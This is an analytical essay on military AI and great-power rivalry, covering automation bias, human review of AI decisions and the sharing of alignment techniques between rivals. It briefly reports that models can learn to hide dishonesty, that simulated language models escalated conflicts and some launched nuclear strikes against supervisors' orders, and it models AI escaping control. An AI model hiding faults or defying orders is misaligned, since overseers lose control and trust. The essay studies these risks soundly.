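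Market pressure should therefore remove frequent, visible failures more effectively than rare ones or those that a system conceals. The Center for AI Policy warns that training away dishonest behaviour can teach a model to hide it. If developers fix the visible failures first, customers' trust may rise faster than the danger of losing control falls. Rival states would then lose a reason for caution without gaining the full safety benefit.

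### False alarms and the people who check them

Armed forces need highly reliable systems because some of their mistakes can start a war, and early-warning systems are the clearest case. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false, partly because the system showed only five missiles and partly because he did not fully trust the new equipment. A more reliable system might not have raised the alarm, but if it had, Petrov would have had less reason to doubt it.

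A more reliable warning system can make a country less safe if the officer on duty trusts it too much. Suppose a system gives one false alarm a year and the officer believes 1 percent of them. The officer then believes a false alarm about once a century. If better technology cuts false alarms to one every ten years and the officer stays as sceptical as before, this happens about once in a thousand years. But if the officer has come to trust the system and believes 20 percent of its false alarms, it happens about every 50 years. The improvement makes the country safer only if the officer believes fewer than 10 percent of the false alarms.

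The officer should still expect most alarms to be false, even if the extra trust may feel reasonable. If the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and neither system ever misses one, an alarm from the old system has about a 0.1 percent chance of being real. With the better system, the chance is still only 1 percent, because real attacks are much rarer than even its few false alarms.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a 2024 study in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among people with the most knowledge. The participants were members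 of the public, so trained officers may behave differently. Still, the result suggests armed forces could be especially prone to the bias while the technology is new to them.

The same bias can lead to accidental attacks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, examines these incidents in his 2018 book *Army of None*. The crews could have intervened, but they relied heavily on a system that usually identified its targets correctly.

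In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 RAND Corporation study, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned that governments may feel pressure to use AI before it is mature, and that an enemy may find ways to deceive it. They also thought that sufficiently capable systems could make nuclear rivals less suspicious of each other by giving them better information. On that view, the most dangerous period comes when AI works well enough that leaders choose to use it but still makes serious mistakes.

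### Fewer errors per decision, and more decisions

Armed forces want AI partly for speed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme to connect information from every part of the armed forces, so that AI can analyse it and commanders can decide faster. The programme also aims to include the communications that control nuclear weapons. Defence companies also sell software that assigns tasks to drones automatically and proposes how to find and strike targets.

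Commanders may let an AI system make more decisions as it becomes more reliable. Suppose a system makes 1,000 targeting decisions a year and gets 1 percent of them wrong, or 10 in total. If its error rate falls tenfold, to 0.1 percent, and commanders respond by giving it 20 times as many decisions, it will make 20 errors a year. The system's total errors rise whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

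But the system may have taken over some of those decisions from people, who also make mistakes. Suppose people get 0.5 percent of such decisions wrong.

| Source of the 19,000 extra decisions | Total errors before | Total errors after |
|---|---|---|
| All are new | 10 | 20 |
| Half are new and half were human decisions | 58 | 20 |
| All were human decisions | 105 | 20 |

Total errors fall if people were already making more than 2,000 of the 19,000 decisions. The outcome depends largely on whether the military uses AI to do its existing work or to do more, such as flying many more armed drones. Rivalry encourages militaries to do more, since each side wants to match the other's forces.

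The timing of errors also matters, not just their number. Copies of the same software can all fail at once, whereas different people tend to make mistakes at different times. A rival could dismiss 20 mistaken strikes spread over a year as accidents, but would probably see 20 in one hour as an attack.

Higher speed also makes a fault harder to contain. If a commander takes five minutes to notice a fault and stop the system, a system that makes 2 decisions a minute will have acted on 10 by then, and one that makes 200 a minute will have acted on 1,000. Scharre warns of a "flash war", in which automated forces on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs helped cause the sudden stock-market crash of May 2010. Each side could have tested its own system thoroughly and still not know how the two would interact.

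Reliability tests are also a weak guide to how AI will perform in war because an enemy will look for conditions in which a system fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures performance under natural variation and accidental faults, but not under deliberate attack. Petrova and Burden found that robustness, which includes resistance to deliberate manipulation, was the weakest category for 14 of the 24 models they tested, including the best three. They tested chatbots, not weapons, but many military systems will use similar models.

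A reliable system may also make escalation more likely if it is badly aligned. Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which five language models played national decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose extreme violence, including nuclear strikes. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. The models in both studies are now well behind the best available, so the results don't measure current systems. But any model that consistently preferred escalation would pose the same danger.

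### When commanders stop checking

Commanders can require a person to approve each decision, but review takes time and prevents fewer errors as the machine improves. Suppose each error does 1,000 units of harm, a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, and the delay does 2 units of harm per decision. Review is worthwhile as long as the machine's error rate is above 0.25 percent.

| Machine's error rate | Value of errors prevented, per decision | Is review worth a delay cost of 2? | Errors that get through, per 1,000 decisions |
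|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | Yes | 2 |
| 0.3% | 2.4 | Yes | 0.6 |
| 0.24% | 1.9 | No | 2.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | No | 1 |

When the machine's error rate falls from 0.3 to 0.24 percent, the commander stops checking its output, and four times as many errors get through. This is a form of risk compensation. For the commander, the time saved slightly outweighs the extra errors. Civilians and the rival state gain nothing from the saved time and may suffer from the errors. If the error rate falls further, to 0.1 percent, fewer errors get through, but still more than when the rate was 0.3 percent and a person was checking.

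A faster rival makes the delay from review more harmful. If the harm from delay rises from 2 to 10 because enemy missiles arrive sooner, the commander will stop checking even a machine with a 1 percent error rate, and 10 errors per 1,000 decisions will get through instead of 2. The commander then gives up control because the rival is faster, even though the machine is no more reliable. Since nobody is checking its decisions, a more reliable machine would reduce the harm from errors.

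### The Shenzhen statement on military decisions

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and reportedly agreed on a limit on the military use of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television the next day that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI.

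In the same interview, Bessent also described a narrower rule, under which neither side would launch a major military operation without human involvement. This rule would cover a decision to start a war but, unlike a rule for all military decisions, would not cover a ship's automatic defence against incoming missiles. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the rule would work.

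The two leaders disagreed about AI regulation more generally. At the same talks, Trump warned that rules could hold back innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In an interview, Bessent said that competition would not affect the military agreement and that American companies needed to keep their lead. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips.

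Requiring a person to approve each attack a machine recommends can improve decisions even when the person makes far more mistakes than the machine. Suppose a machine wrongly recommends an attack once in every 1,000 cases, and a person wrongly approves one in ten of those recommendations. A wrongful attack then happens once in 10,000 cases, so human approval prevents nine out of ten wrongful attacks even though the person's error rate is 100 times the machine's.

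The calculation holds only if the person judges independently. If automation bias leads the person to approve nine in ten of the wrong recommendations, human approval prevents only one wrongful attack in ten. Time pressure has a similar effect. An officer who spends 30 seconds on each recommendation can review 120 an hour, while one who approves 1,200 an hour has three seconds for each. Both officers are "involved", so a rule that requires only involvement could still be met after human judgement had stopped making much difference.

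People who must approve attacks will also sometimes block or delay one that the machine was right to recommend. A state with forces that can survive a first strike can usually take time to decide whether to start a war, and a mistake would be catastrophic. In missile defence, a delay of seconds may mean losing a ship. A rule that requires human approval only for starting a war is therefore much more likely to last than a broader one. Leaders also have a political reason to keep it, since they want to decide themselves whether to go to war, just as they wanted locks to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

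A state would struggle to check whether its rival was following even the narrow rule. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which looked identical from outside although a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable measurement can show whether a person will make the decision in a crisis, and a government could remove the requirement by changing its software. If one side believes the other has done so, it may fear losing the war if it waits for its own officers to decide. The rule is therefore most secure where each side would want to keep a person in charge whatever its rival did.

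## Progress held by one side and progress held by both

In most of the examples so far, AI became safer for both rivals at once. In practice, one side will usually solve a problem first and then have to decide whether to share the solution. Keeping it secret can provoke the rival, even if the solution makes a catastrophe less likely.

### What the other side sees

Suppose State A finds a way to control its most advanced systems, and State B hears about it but cannot copy it. B can infer that A now has less reason to pause. If A was holding back because it feared its own AI, it no longer has that restraint, whatever its government says about its plans.

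B must also expect A's project to succeed. A state that is behind may hope that the leader's systems will fail harmlessly, perhaps by proving too erratic to use, which would give it time to catch up. Better alignment makes such a failure less likely.

While A was pausing, B could pause too and keep an even chance of winning, but once A races, B will probably lose if it pauses. B may therefore speed up even though its own systems are as dangerous as before. Participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment similarly tended to follow an opponent's unsafe move.

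A's advance partly benefits B, because a catastrophe caused by A's AI would have destroyed B as well. Whether B is better or worse off overall depends on what the two states were doing before the advance.

### An advance that only one side has

The earlier example of two equal states can show how these effects combine. Each state values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −3. If both pause or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A state that races alone wins 90 percent of the time. Only racing can cause a catastrophe. If one state races alone, its risk of causing one applies whichever state wins. If both race, only the winner's risk applies.

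At first, racing carries a 15 percent risk for either state, which is high enough to keep a mutual pause stable.

Now suppose A's risk falls to 1 percent while B's stays at 15. Racing alone becomes worth 0.861 to A, so A races even if B pauses. If B races too, the risk of catastrophe is the average of 1 and 15 percent, or 8 percent, and B gets 0.5 × 0.85 − 3 × 0.08 = 0.185. B therefore races, because pausing would give it only 0.1 × 0.99 − 3 × 0.01 = 0.069.

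| Situation | Risk of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No progress, both pause | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No progress, both race | 15% | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Only A has the technique, both race | 8% | 0.255 | 0.185 |
| A shares the technique, both race | 1% | 0.465 | 0.465 |

If the states had been pausing, A's breakthrough leaves A itself worse off, with 0.255 instead of 0.5. If they had been racing, both gain from it, though A gains more.

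A might hold back because it foresees that racing would end the pause. This deters A only if B can watch it closely and respond quickly. The longer B takes to notice that A is racing, the closer A comes to the 0.861 it would get by racing alone. A government that has just solved its control problem will also find it hard to persuade anyone that it is still too frightened to use the result.

A cannot remove the danger by further improving its own technique alone. Even if A's systems became perfectly safe, the risk would be 7.5 percent if B's did not change, because B would win half the time. A smaller advance would be worse. If A's risk fell only to 10 percent, A would have just enough reason to break the pause, B would follow, and the overall risk would be 12.5 percent. A's payoff would drop from 0.5 to 0.075.

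A one-sided advance can bring the risk close to zero if it also puts the rival out of contention. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* models this with competitors that buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance, which helps them win. A modest discount for one competitor can reduce overall safety, because that competitor buys more performance and more capable systems are harder to make safe. With a large enough discount, the others can barely compete, so the favoured competitor can afford to spend heavily on safety, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 1.

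The discount in that model applies to computing power, but an alignment technique that freed enough resources for other work could have a similar effect. In the illustration, if the technique also raised A's chance of winning from 50 to 95 percent when both race, the risk would fall from 8 to 1.7 percent. The model assumes that the reward for winning is fixed, so the favoured competitor has no reason to keep improving performance once it is far ahead. A state that wants ever more military power might keep improving it anyway.

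### Does the leader gain by sharing?

If A gives B the technique, the risk falls from 8 to 1 percent and A's payoff rises from 0.255 to 0.465. A gains even though it gets nothing in return, because B becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe. The gain depends on A preferring defeat to catastrophe, which the American government in Katzke and Futerman's example does not.

One objection is that the technique may make B's AI more capable as well as safer, as human-feedback training did for language models. In the illustration, A starts with a 50 percent chance of winning the race and still gains by sharing as long as that chance stays above 29 percent. The acceptable drop is smaller for a state that is well ahead. If A's chance starts at 80 percent, B's dangerous systems matter less often, and A gains by sharing only if its chance stays above about 72 percent. These figures assume that B races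 whether or not A shares.

Sharing progress can also lead a paused rival to start racing. Suppose B's risk is 25 percent instead of 15. If A races, B does better to pause. A then faces almost no competition, so it has little reason to share progress that would bring B back into the race.

| What A shares | B's risk from racing | B's response | Overall risk | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
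| Nothing | 25% | Pauses | 1% | 0.861 | 0.069 |
| Part of the technique | 20% | Races | 10.5% | 0.180 | 0.085 |
| All of it | 1% | Races | 1% | 0.465 | 0.465 |

Sharing part of the technique is by far the worst choice for A here. It makes B's systems just safe enough for B to join the race, which B does once the risk falls below about 21 percent, and B hardly benefits. A leader considering sharing would therefore want to know how dangerous the rival believes its own systems are, which the rival may not want to reveal.

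B might also pause if the loser's AI could cause a catastrophe too. With risks of 1 and 15 percent, and each system able to fail on its own, racing would be worth −0.055 to B and pausing 0.069. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar response in their model of races under uncertainty, where less capable competitors take more care if they can cause a disaster even when they lose. But they also find a stronger effect in the other direction, in which a competitor neglects its own precautions more when they cover only part of the danger. They suggest that outsiders who want to reduce the danger could share safety knowledge with the leader, whereas most proposals have the leader helping the laggard.

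### What rivals could share without giving secrets away

A technique may also reveal something its owner wants to hide. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines this risk and three others for four kinds of work. Joint work could also advance AI capability everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, or give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

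| Kind of work | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a project used | Inspectors could learn about hardware and security |
| Protocols | Agreeing what counts as an AI incident | States could bend standards to their own advantage |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | The same computers could serve capability research |
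| Evaluation | Testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks | Tests could expose secrets or help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification and protocols the easier areas. Writing protocols mostly means recording what everyone already knows, and verification can be limited to claims that both sides already understand. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A rival could still build a weakness into the verification tools and later use it to fake compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

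Evaluation is harder to share safely because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and developers later wrote the instruction into some products. A state that wants a dangerous ability can also use a good test of that ability as a target. Rivals could avoid much of this risk by working together on less sensitive tests, such as whether a model makes false statements, or on general problems, such as models having already seen the test questions during training.

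Governments have done less of this than researchers have. China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign authors.

The four kinds of work do not include methods for aligning a model, which in the illustration would lower B's risk from 15 percent to 1. Verification would instead help by letting each state see that the other was still pausing. The work that rivals can most easily share may therefore do more to preserve a pause than to make a race safer.

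One exception is testing the systems that monitor an AI and block dangerous actions. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could test these systems together with less risk than if they tested the models themselves. Better monitoring could also make a race safer, provided each side applied what it learned to its own models.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could ask for something in return. In the illustration with risks of 1 and 15 percent, B gets 0.185 by racing and 0.069 by standing aside, so it would need at least 0.116 to give up the race. A would get 0.861 if B stood aside. It could give B 0.116 and keep 0.745, more than the 0.465 it would get by giving the technique away.

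That bargain works only if B believes A would otherwise withhold the technique. A has little reason to withhold it, because A prefers racing a safe rival to racing a dangerous one. If B expects to get the technique anyway, it will want 0.396 to stand aside, and A will be left with 0.465, no more than it would get by sharing the technique for nothing. A pure safety technique is therefore a poor bargaining chip, and the leader needs to offer other knowledge that it would be willing to withhold.

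A would also have to keep paying after it was far ahead, when B could no longer punish it for stopping. In a preliminary draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) propose a way around this problem. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states with civilian nuclear technology while checking that they are not building weapons.

In their model, two states do research on ordinary AI, which is useful straight away. Any discovery might also produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race, but nobody knows in advance which one will. Research sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. The state with more knowledge can share some of it, and the recipient can use it without repeating the accidents.

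Under the deal, the laggard stops its research, and the leader hands over an older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to what they would have done without it, which often means racing until one wins. The leader is sure to get the breakthrough first, the laggard gets useful technology for free, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

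Cash payments would let the gap grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader could stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and might refuse the deal at the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager also find some conditions in which only payments work. Sharing works better when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the final breakthrough is probably far off.

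### How large a gap allows a deal

If ordinary AI advances are not worth much, a deal becomes possible once the laggard is far enough behind, or the laggard may give up. If those advances are worth more and the stakes of the breakthrough are high, a deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the "Goldilocks effect".

In the worked example, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery that extends the frontier has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. A deal would last 25 periods on average. These numbers also determine the laggard's chances of winning an all-out race, which help to explain who would accept a deal.

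| Leader's head start | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Would the leader keep a deal? | Would the laggard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | 35% | Yes | No |
| 2 discoveries | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 discoveries | 17% | No | Yes |

In this example, only a head start of two allows a deal. With a head start of one, the laggard's chances are too good to give up. With three or more, the leader is confident enough to stop sharing and race. Other parameter values allow a deal over a wider range of head starts.

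Higher stakes can make a deal easier. If losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader would not keep it because it would have too little to fear from losing. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but the model cannot be used to judge whether that is the right size for a deal, because it does not convert discoveries into months.

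Safer technology can make such a deal harder to keep. The leader shares partly to prevent the accidents that a racing laggard would cause. If accidents become rarer or less harmful, the leader has less to lose by breaking its word, and it would keep a deal with a distant laggard in a narrower range of conditions. An alignment advance could therefore give the leader something valuable to share but less reason to share it.

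Stafford and Trager find that a deal can survive without perfect monitoring. In one version of their model, the laggard can do research in secret, but using the results or having an accident would expose it. In another, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over discoveries one at a time on a fixed schedule. A run of bad luck can leave the leader with nothing to hand over, and the laggard cannot tell that from cheating. Deals are possible in both versions for some parameter values, although each version hides only one side's behaviour.

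Their historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the UN General Assembly approved in 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted only to stop weapons from spreading. Other states, several of which American intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, refused to give up that option without something in return. The final text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Only nine of the roughly 40 countries that could build nuclear weapons have them.

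The treaty's record is disputed. Historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that gave up the bomb, and some studies find that civilian nuclear help made recipients more likely to seek the bomb. Also, the superpowers already had their weapons, whereas a laggard in an AI race would have to give up its chance at the decisive technology before anyone had built it.

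### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared the basic design with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on a 2024 study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both sides saw a clear benefit in preventing accidental escalation. The early locks were also simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

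The United States later declined to share lock technology with China and Pakistan. By then engineers had built the locks deep into the warhead, so explaining them would have revealed more about its design. This fits Hatz's conclusion from nuclear cooperation that sharing complex safety technology takes more trust.

The first locks were close to an ideal case because they did not make a warhead more powerful, and their owner could test them without showing the rest of the weapon. Many alignment techniques change how the whole model behaves, and some make it more useful. They are more like the later locks, or even harder to separate from what they protect.

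The locks are also a test of whether safer weapons spread more widely. By early 1961 the United States had placed about 500 nuclear warheads in Europe for use by its NATO allies. On some missiles, an American held one launch key and an allied officer held the other. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), says American custody "hung by the thin thread" of one key.

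President Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending warheads to allied forces until plans for locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. In April 1962 Kennedy allowed shipments to resume, and in the same order he directed the Atomic Energy Commission to develop and produce the locks as soon as it could.

*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), a record of a meeting with members of Congress that May, put the planned number of warheads for allied forces at about 1,580 by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, confirmed that the new warheads would go out before they had locks. Work on locks for the first type of missile would begin that summer and might last until the autumn of 1963. In June, Kennedy used the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) to extend the commitment to every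 nuclear weapon under NATO commands, including those for American forces.

The number of warheads for allied forces therefore roughly tripled while the locks were still being introduced. The locks had to cut the risk of unauthorised use per warhead by more than 68 percent for the total risk to end up lower than before. They may well have done so once installed, but until then they did not protect the new warheads.

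It is less clear that the locks caused the increase. According to the briefing record, the Defense Department decided to resume shipments after studying custody and improving protection, which suggests that safety measures removed an obstacle. But Gilpatric's main reasons were military need and promises to allies. The United States had already sold them aircraft and missiles meant to carry nuclear warheads, and he thought it had to supply the warheads. Without the locks, the shipments would probably still have gone ahead, though perhaps later or in smaller numbers.

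Other precautions did not last under pressure. In April, Kennedy had kept the more powerful two-stage weapons off aircraft on quick alert. In October, during the Cuban missile crisis, a new order cancelled part of the April terms and allowed crews to load weapons on NATO alert aircraft.

Senator Henry Jackson objected at the briefing that the shipments amounted to proliferation and would hurt the chances of an agreement with Moscow to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Bundy replied that the Soviet Union knew about the warheads and accepted that Americans controlled them. Better locks would support that belief but would not reduce the number of warheads facing the Soviet Union.

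Sharing the design with Moscow also did not slow the wider build-up. Stafford and Trager recount that both superpowers kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles for most of the Cold War. The numbers began to fall only in the late 1980s, as the two sides negotiated a separate treaty that limited each to about 6,000 warheads.

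## What rivals still fear when AI can be controlled

Coded locks on nuclear warheads reassured Washington and Moscow that nobody could fire the other side's weapons without orders, but gave neither any reason to trust the people giving those orders. Good alignment could leave AI rivals in the same position. If both sides know that an advanced AI will obey whoever builds it, they no longer share the danger of an AI that nobody controls, but each still loses if the other builds the system first and uses it to get its way.

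Alignment can make that danger worse, because an obedient system is a better tool for coercion. A government that threatens a rival has to convince it that the threat will be carried out if it refuses and won't be if it gives in, and a government that can't control its own AI can't promise either. Progress in alignment would also remove one possible reason for restraint. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that Chinese leaders might not attack American AI projects partly because they might doubt Washington's ability to control and use an AGI built by an American company.

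Rendall and colleagues also warn that states that don't put power first would lose influence to those that do, and that this could lead to catastrophe even if AI systems are aligned.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains how two states can fail to reach such a settlement even when each knows the other's strength and aims perfectly.

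A state whose power is about to grow will soon be able to demand more. It can promise not to, but no court or police force can enforce that promise, and both sides know the state will have a reason to break it. Its declining rival can either accept worse terms later or fight now, while its chances are better. If the rival expects to lose a lot of power compared with the damage a war would do, it fights. It may do so even if it never expects to be invaded, because, as Fearon puts it, it fears the peace it will have to accept.

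One of Fearon's examples is July 1914. German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint, the promise would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to put up with the more aggressive policy once Russia was stronger. This problem made Germany much more willing to risk war, though Fearon does not think it caused the First World War by itself.

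*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on LessWrong, applies the argument to superintelligence. Other countries can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty, for example by cutting trade. They could not punish a state with a decisive advantage, so whether it kept its earlier promises would depend on its goodwill.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a simple condition for when a declining state prefers to fight. Let Δ be the expected rise in the other state's chance of winning a war, and *d* the share of the disputed prize that a war would destroy. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it fights whenever

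Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The declining state weighs what it gains by fighting now instead of later against what fighting destroys. The rising state could try to prevent war by making concessions while it is still weak, but it can't concede more than everything in dispute, and a fast shift in power leaves little time to make them.

### When the leader's AI is more likely to work

Suppose two states, a leader in AI and a laggard, are dividing something worth 100. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, and a war would destroy 20 percent of its value, so the laggard can expect 40 from attacking now. An attack would also stop the leader's AI project. If the project goes ahead and the AI works as intended, the leader's chance of winning a war rises to 90 percent.

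As in Powell's model, the laggard has to concede only what the leader could expect from a war. The laggard concedes 72 and keeps 28 if the AI works, and concedes 40 and keeps 60 if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better than attacking only if the chance that the AI works is below 62.5 percent. At 50 percent, waiting is worth 44, so the laggard leaves the project alone. At 80 percent, waiting is worth about 34, so the laggard attacks.

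The result changes if the leader's AI might also escape control and ruin both states, leaving the laggard with nothing.

| AI obeys | AI is useless | AI escapes control | Laggard's value from waiting | Does attacking (40) pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 44 | No |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 34.4 | Yes |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 38 | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 0% | 40.8 | No |
| 90% | 10% | 0% | 31.2 | Yes |

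When there is a 10 percent chance that an AI escapes control, the laggard attacks partly to prevent a disaster. An advance that only makes the escaping systems obey raises the laggard's value of waiting from 38 to 40.8, which removes its reason to attack. If the advance also makes most of the useless systems work, the value of waiting falls to 31.2 and the laggard has reason to attack again. Alignment therefore makes an attack less likely by preventing catastrophes but more likely by turning harmless failures into usable power. Research that mainly makes erratic systems dependable would be more provocative than research that mainly prevents catastrophes.

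The example treats an attack as the start of a full war. A cheaper option, such as sabotage, would tempt the laggard sooner.

### Agreements after loss of control is solved

Rivals might avoid this problem by agreeing on limits that they can check. Aarne and Petrie (2025) study one way to do so, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), in *Part III* of a series on the subject. A flexHEG is a secure processor attached to an AI chip. It could prove to outsiders how the owner is using the chip, or block uses that break agreed rules.

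The two researchers think such devices could help prevent misuse and enforce safe training methods. But they warn that "this basic destabilizing dynamic could remain" even if an agreement fully solved those problems, including loss of control. A small lead in AI could speed up further AI research until the state behind could not practically catch up, and the leader's resulting weapons might threaten that state's nuclear deterrent. They propose two kinds of guarantee.

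A balance-of-power guarantee stops any state from getting too far ahead. States could cap the computing power they use, share access to the best models, or do all their most advanced work in a joint project. Each side could also have the means to disable much of the other's computing power, mainly as leverage in negotiations. These ideas resemble compensation, a practice Fearon describes in older European diplomacy. A state that gained territory was expected to let others gain some too, which gave them less reason to attack it. Similarly, a leader in AI may do better by giving up some of its new strength than by keeping it all and risking war.

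A sovereignty guarantee lets the leader pull ahead but rules out certain uses of its strength. The leader might promise not to develop anything that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful offensive weapons. The first promise could be very hard to check, since inspectors might have to monitor a country's entire research system. To support the second, engineers might train the AI in a drone to refuse offensive missions, which Aarne and Petrie call one of their most speculative ideas.

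Leaders would much prefer a sovereignty guarantee, because they give up less under it. Laggards have a reason to insist early on a balance of power. If they accept the weaker sovereignty guarantee and the leader later invents an unforeseen weapon, they will have lost most of their bargaining power by then.

An appendix to the report works out when such an agreement would last. Each state gets 1 by keeping it. A state that secretly breaks it starts a race, which it wins with probability *w*. Winning is worth *V*, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0. If the race ends in catastrophe with probability *r*, the agreement is stable when

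*V*(1 − *r*)*w* < 1.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Highest safe chance that a violator wins, if winning is worth 1.5 | Same, if winning is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 71% |
| 10% | 74% | 56% |
| 0% | 67% | 50% |

Aarne and Petrie consider a value of 1.5 for winning and a 10 percent risk from racing reasonable, and think inspectors could probably catch a violator before its chance of winning reached 74 percent. If racing were safer, inspectors would have less time. If winning is worth 2 and racing carries no risk, even immediate detection isn't enough, because two equal states would each still have an even chance of winning.

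The risk in this model includes war and deliberate misuse, so alignment would not reduce it to zero. The value of winning matters more here than the remaining risk. At a risk of 10 percent, raising that value from 1.5 to 2 lowers the limit by 18 percentage points, whereas eliminating the risk lowers it by only 7. If obedient AI is also worth more to a would-be conqueror, alignment makes the agreement harder to keep both by reducing the risk and by raising the value of winning.

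### How a leader could promise not to dominate

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make a sovereignty guarantee believable. Its rivals would have to be convinced that it would not use a decisive advantage to "trample" them, meaning to threaten their survival as states. Patell and Guest appeal to American self-interest, since a preventive war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

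Patell and Guest identify two obstacles. The first is that rivals need to know how the United States would behave after it became far more powerful, and its behaviour today may be a poor guide. The second is that American intentions could change, because new people take office and power can change the people who hold it.

The usual way to make a promise believable is to penalize breaking it. In the model, one government may be restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Suppose dominance is worth 10 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and either would lose 5 in a preventive war. If the penalty for breaking the promise is only 4, an aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it has the advantage, and then break it for a net gain of 6. The penalty has to be at least 10 to make an aggressive government keep its promise.

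Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be enough to make it keep its promises. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state would have little to fear from foreign opinion.

Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't work either. With the same numbers, a restrained government would pay up to 5 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 15, because avoiding the war also gives it the chance to dominate. Since an aggressive government would match any payment a restrained one would make, a rival can't use the payment to tell them apart.

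A more promising option is a deposit that the United States would lose if it broke its word. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, having agreed that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. But AI could make the United States so much richer that losing a deposit that seems enormous today would matter little, and the same AI might help it take the chips back by force.

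Patell and Guest also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, but existing proposals might not cover the most important cases. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and last less than a week. New rules for secret weapons programmes could reassure rivals, but might also alarm them by suggesting that such weapons were close.

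### An AI that refuses to conquer

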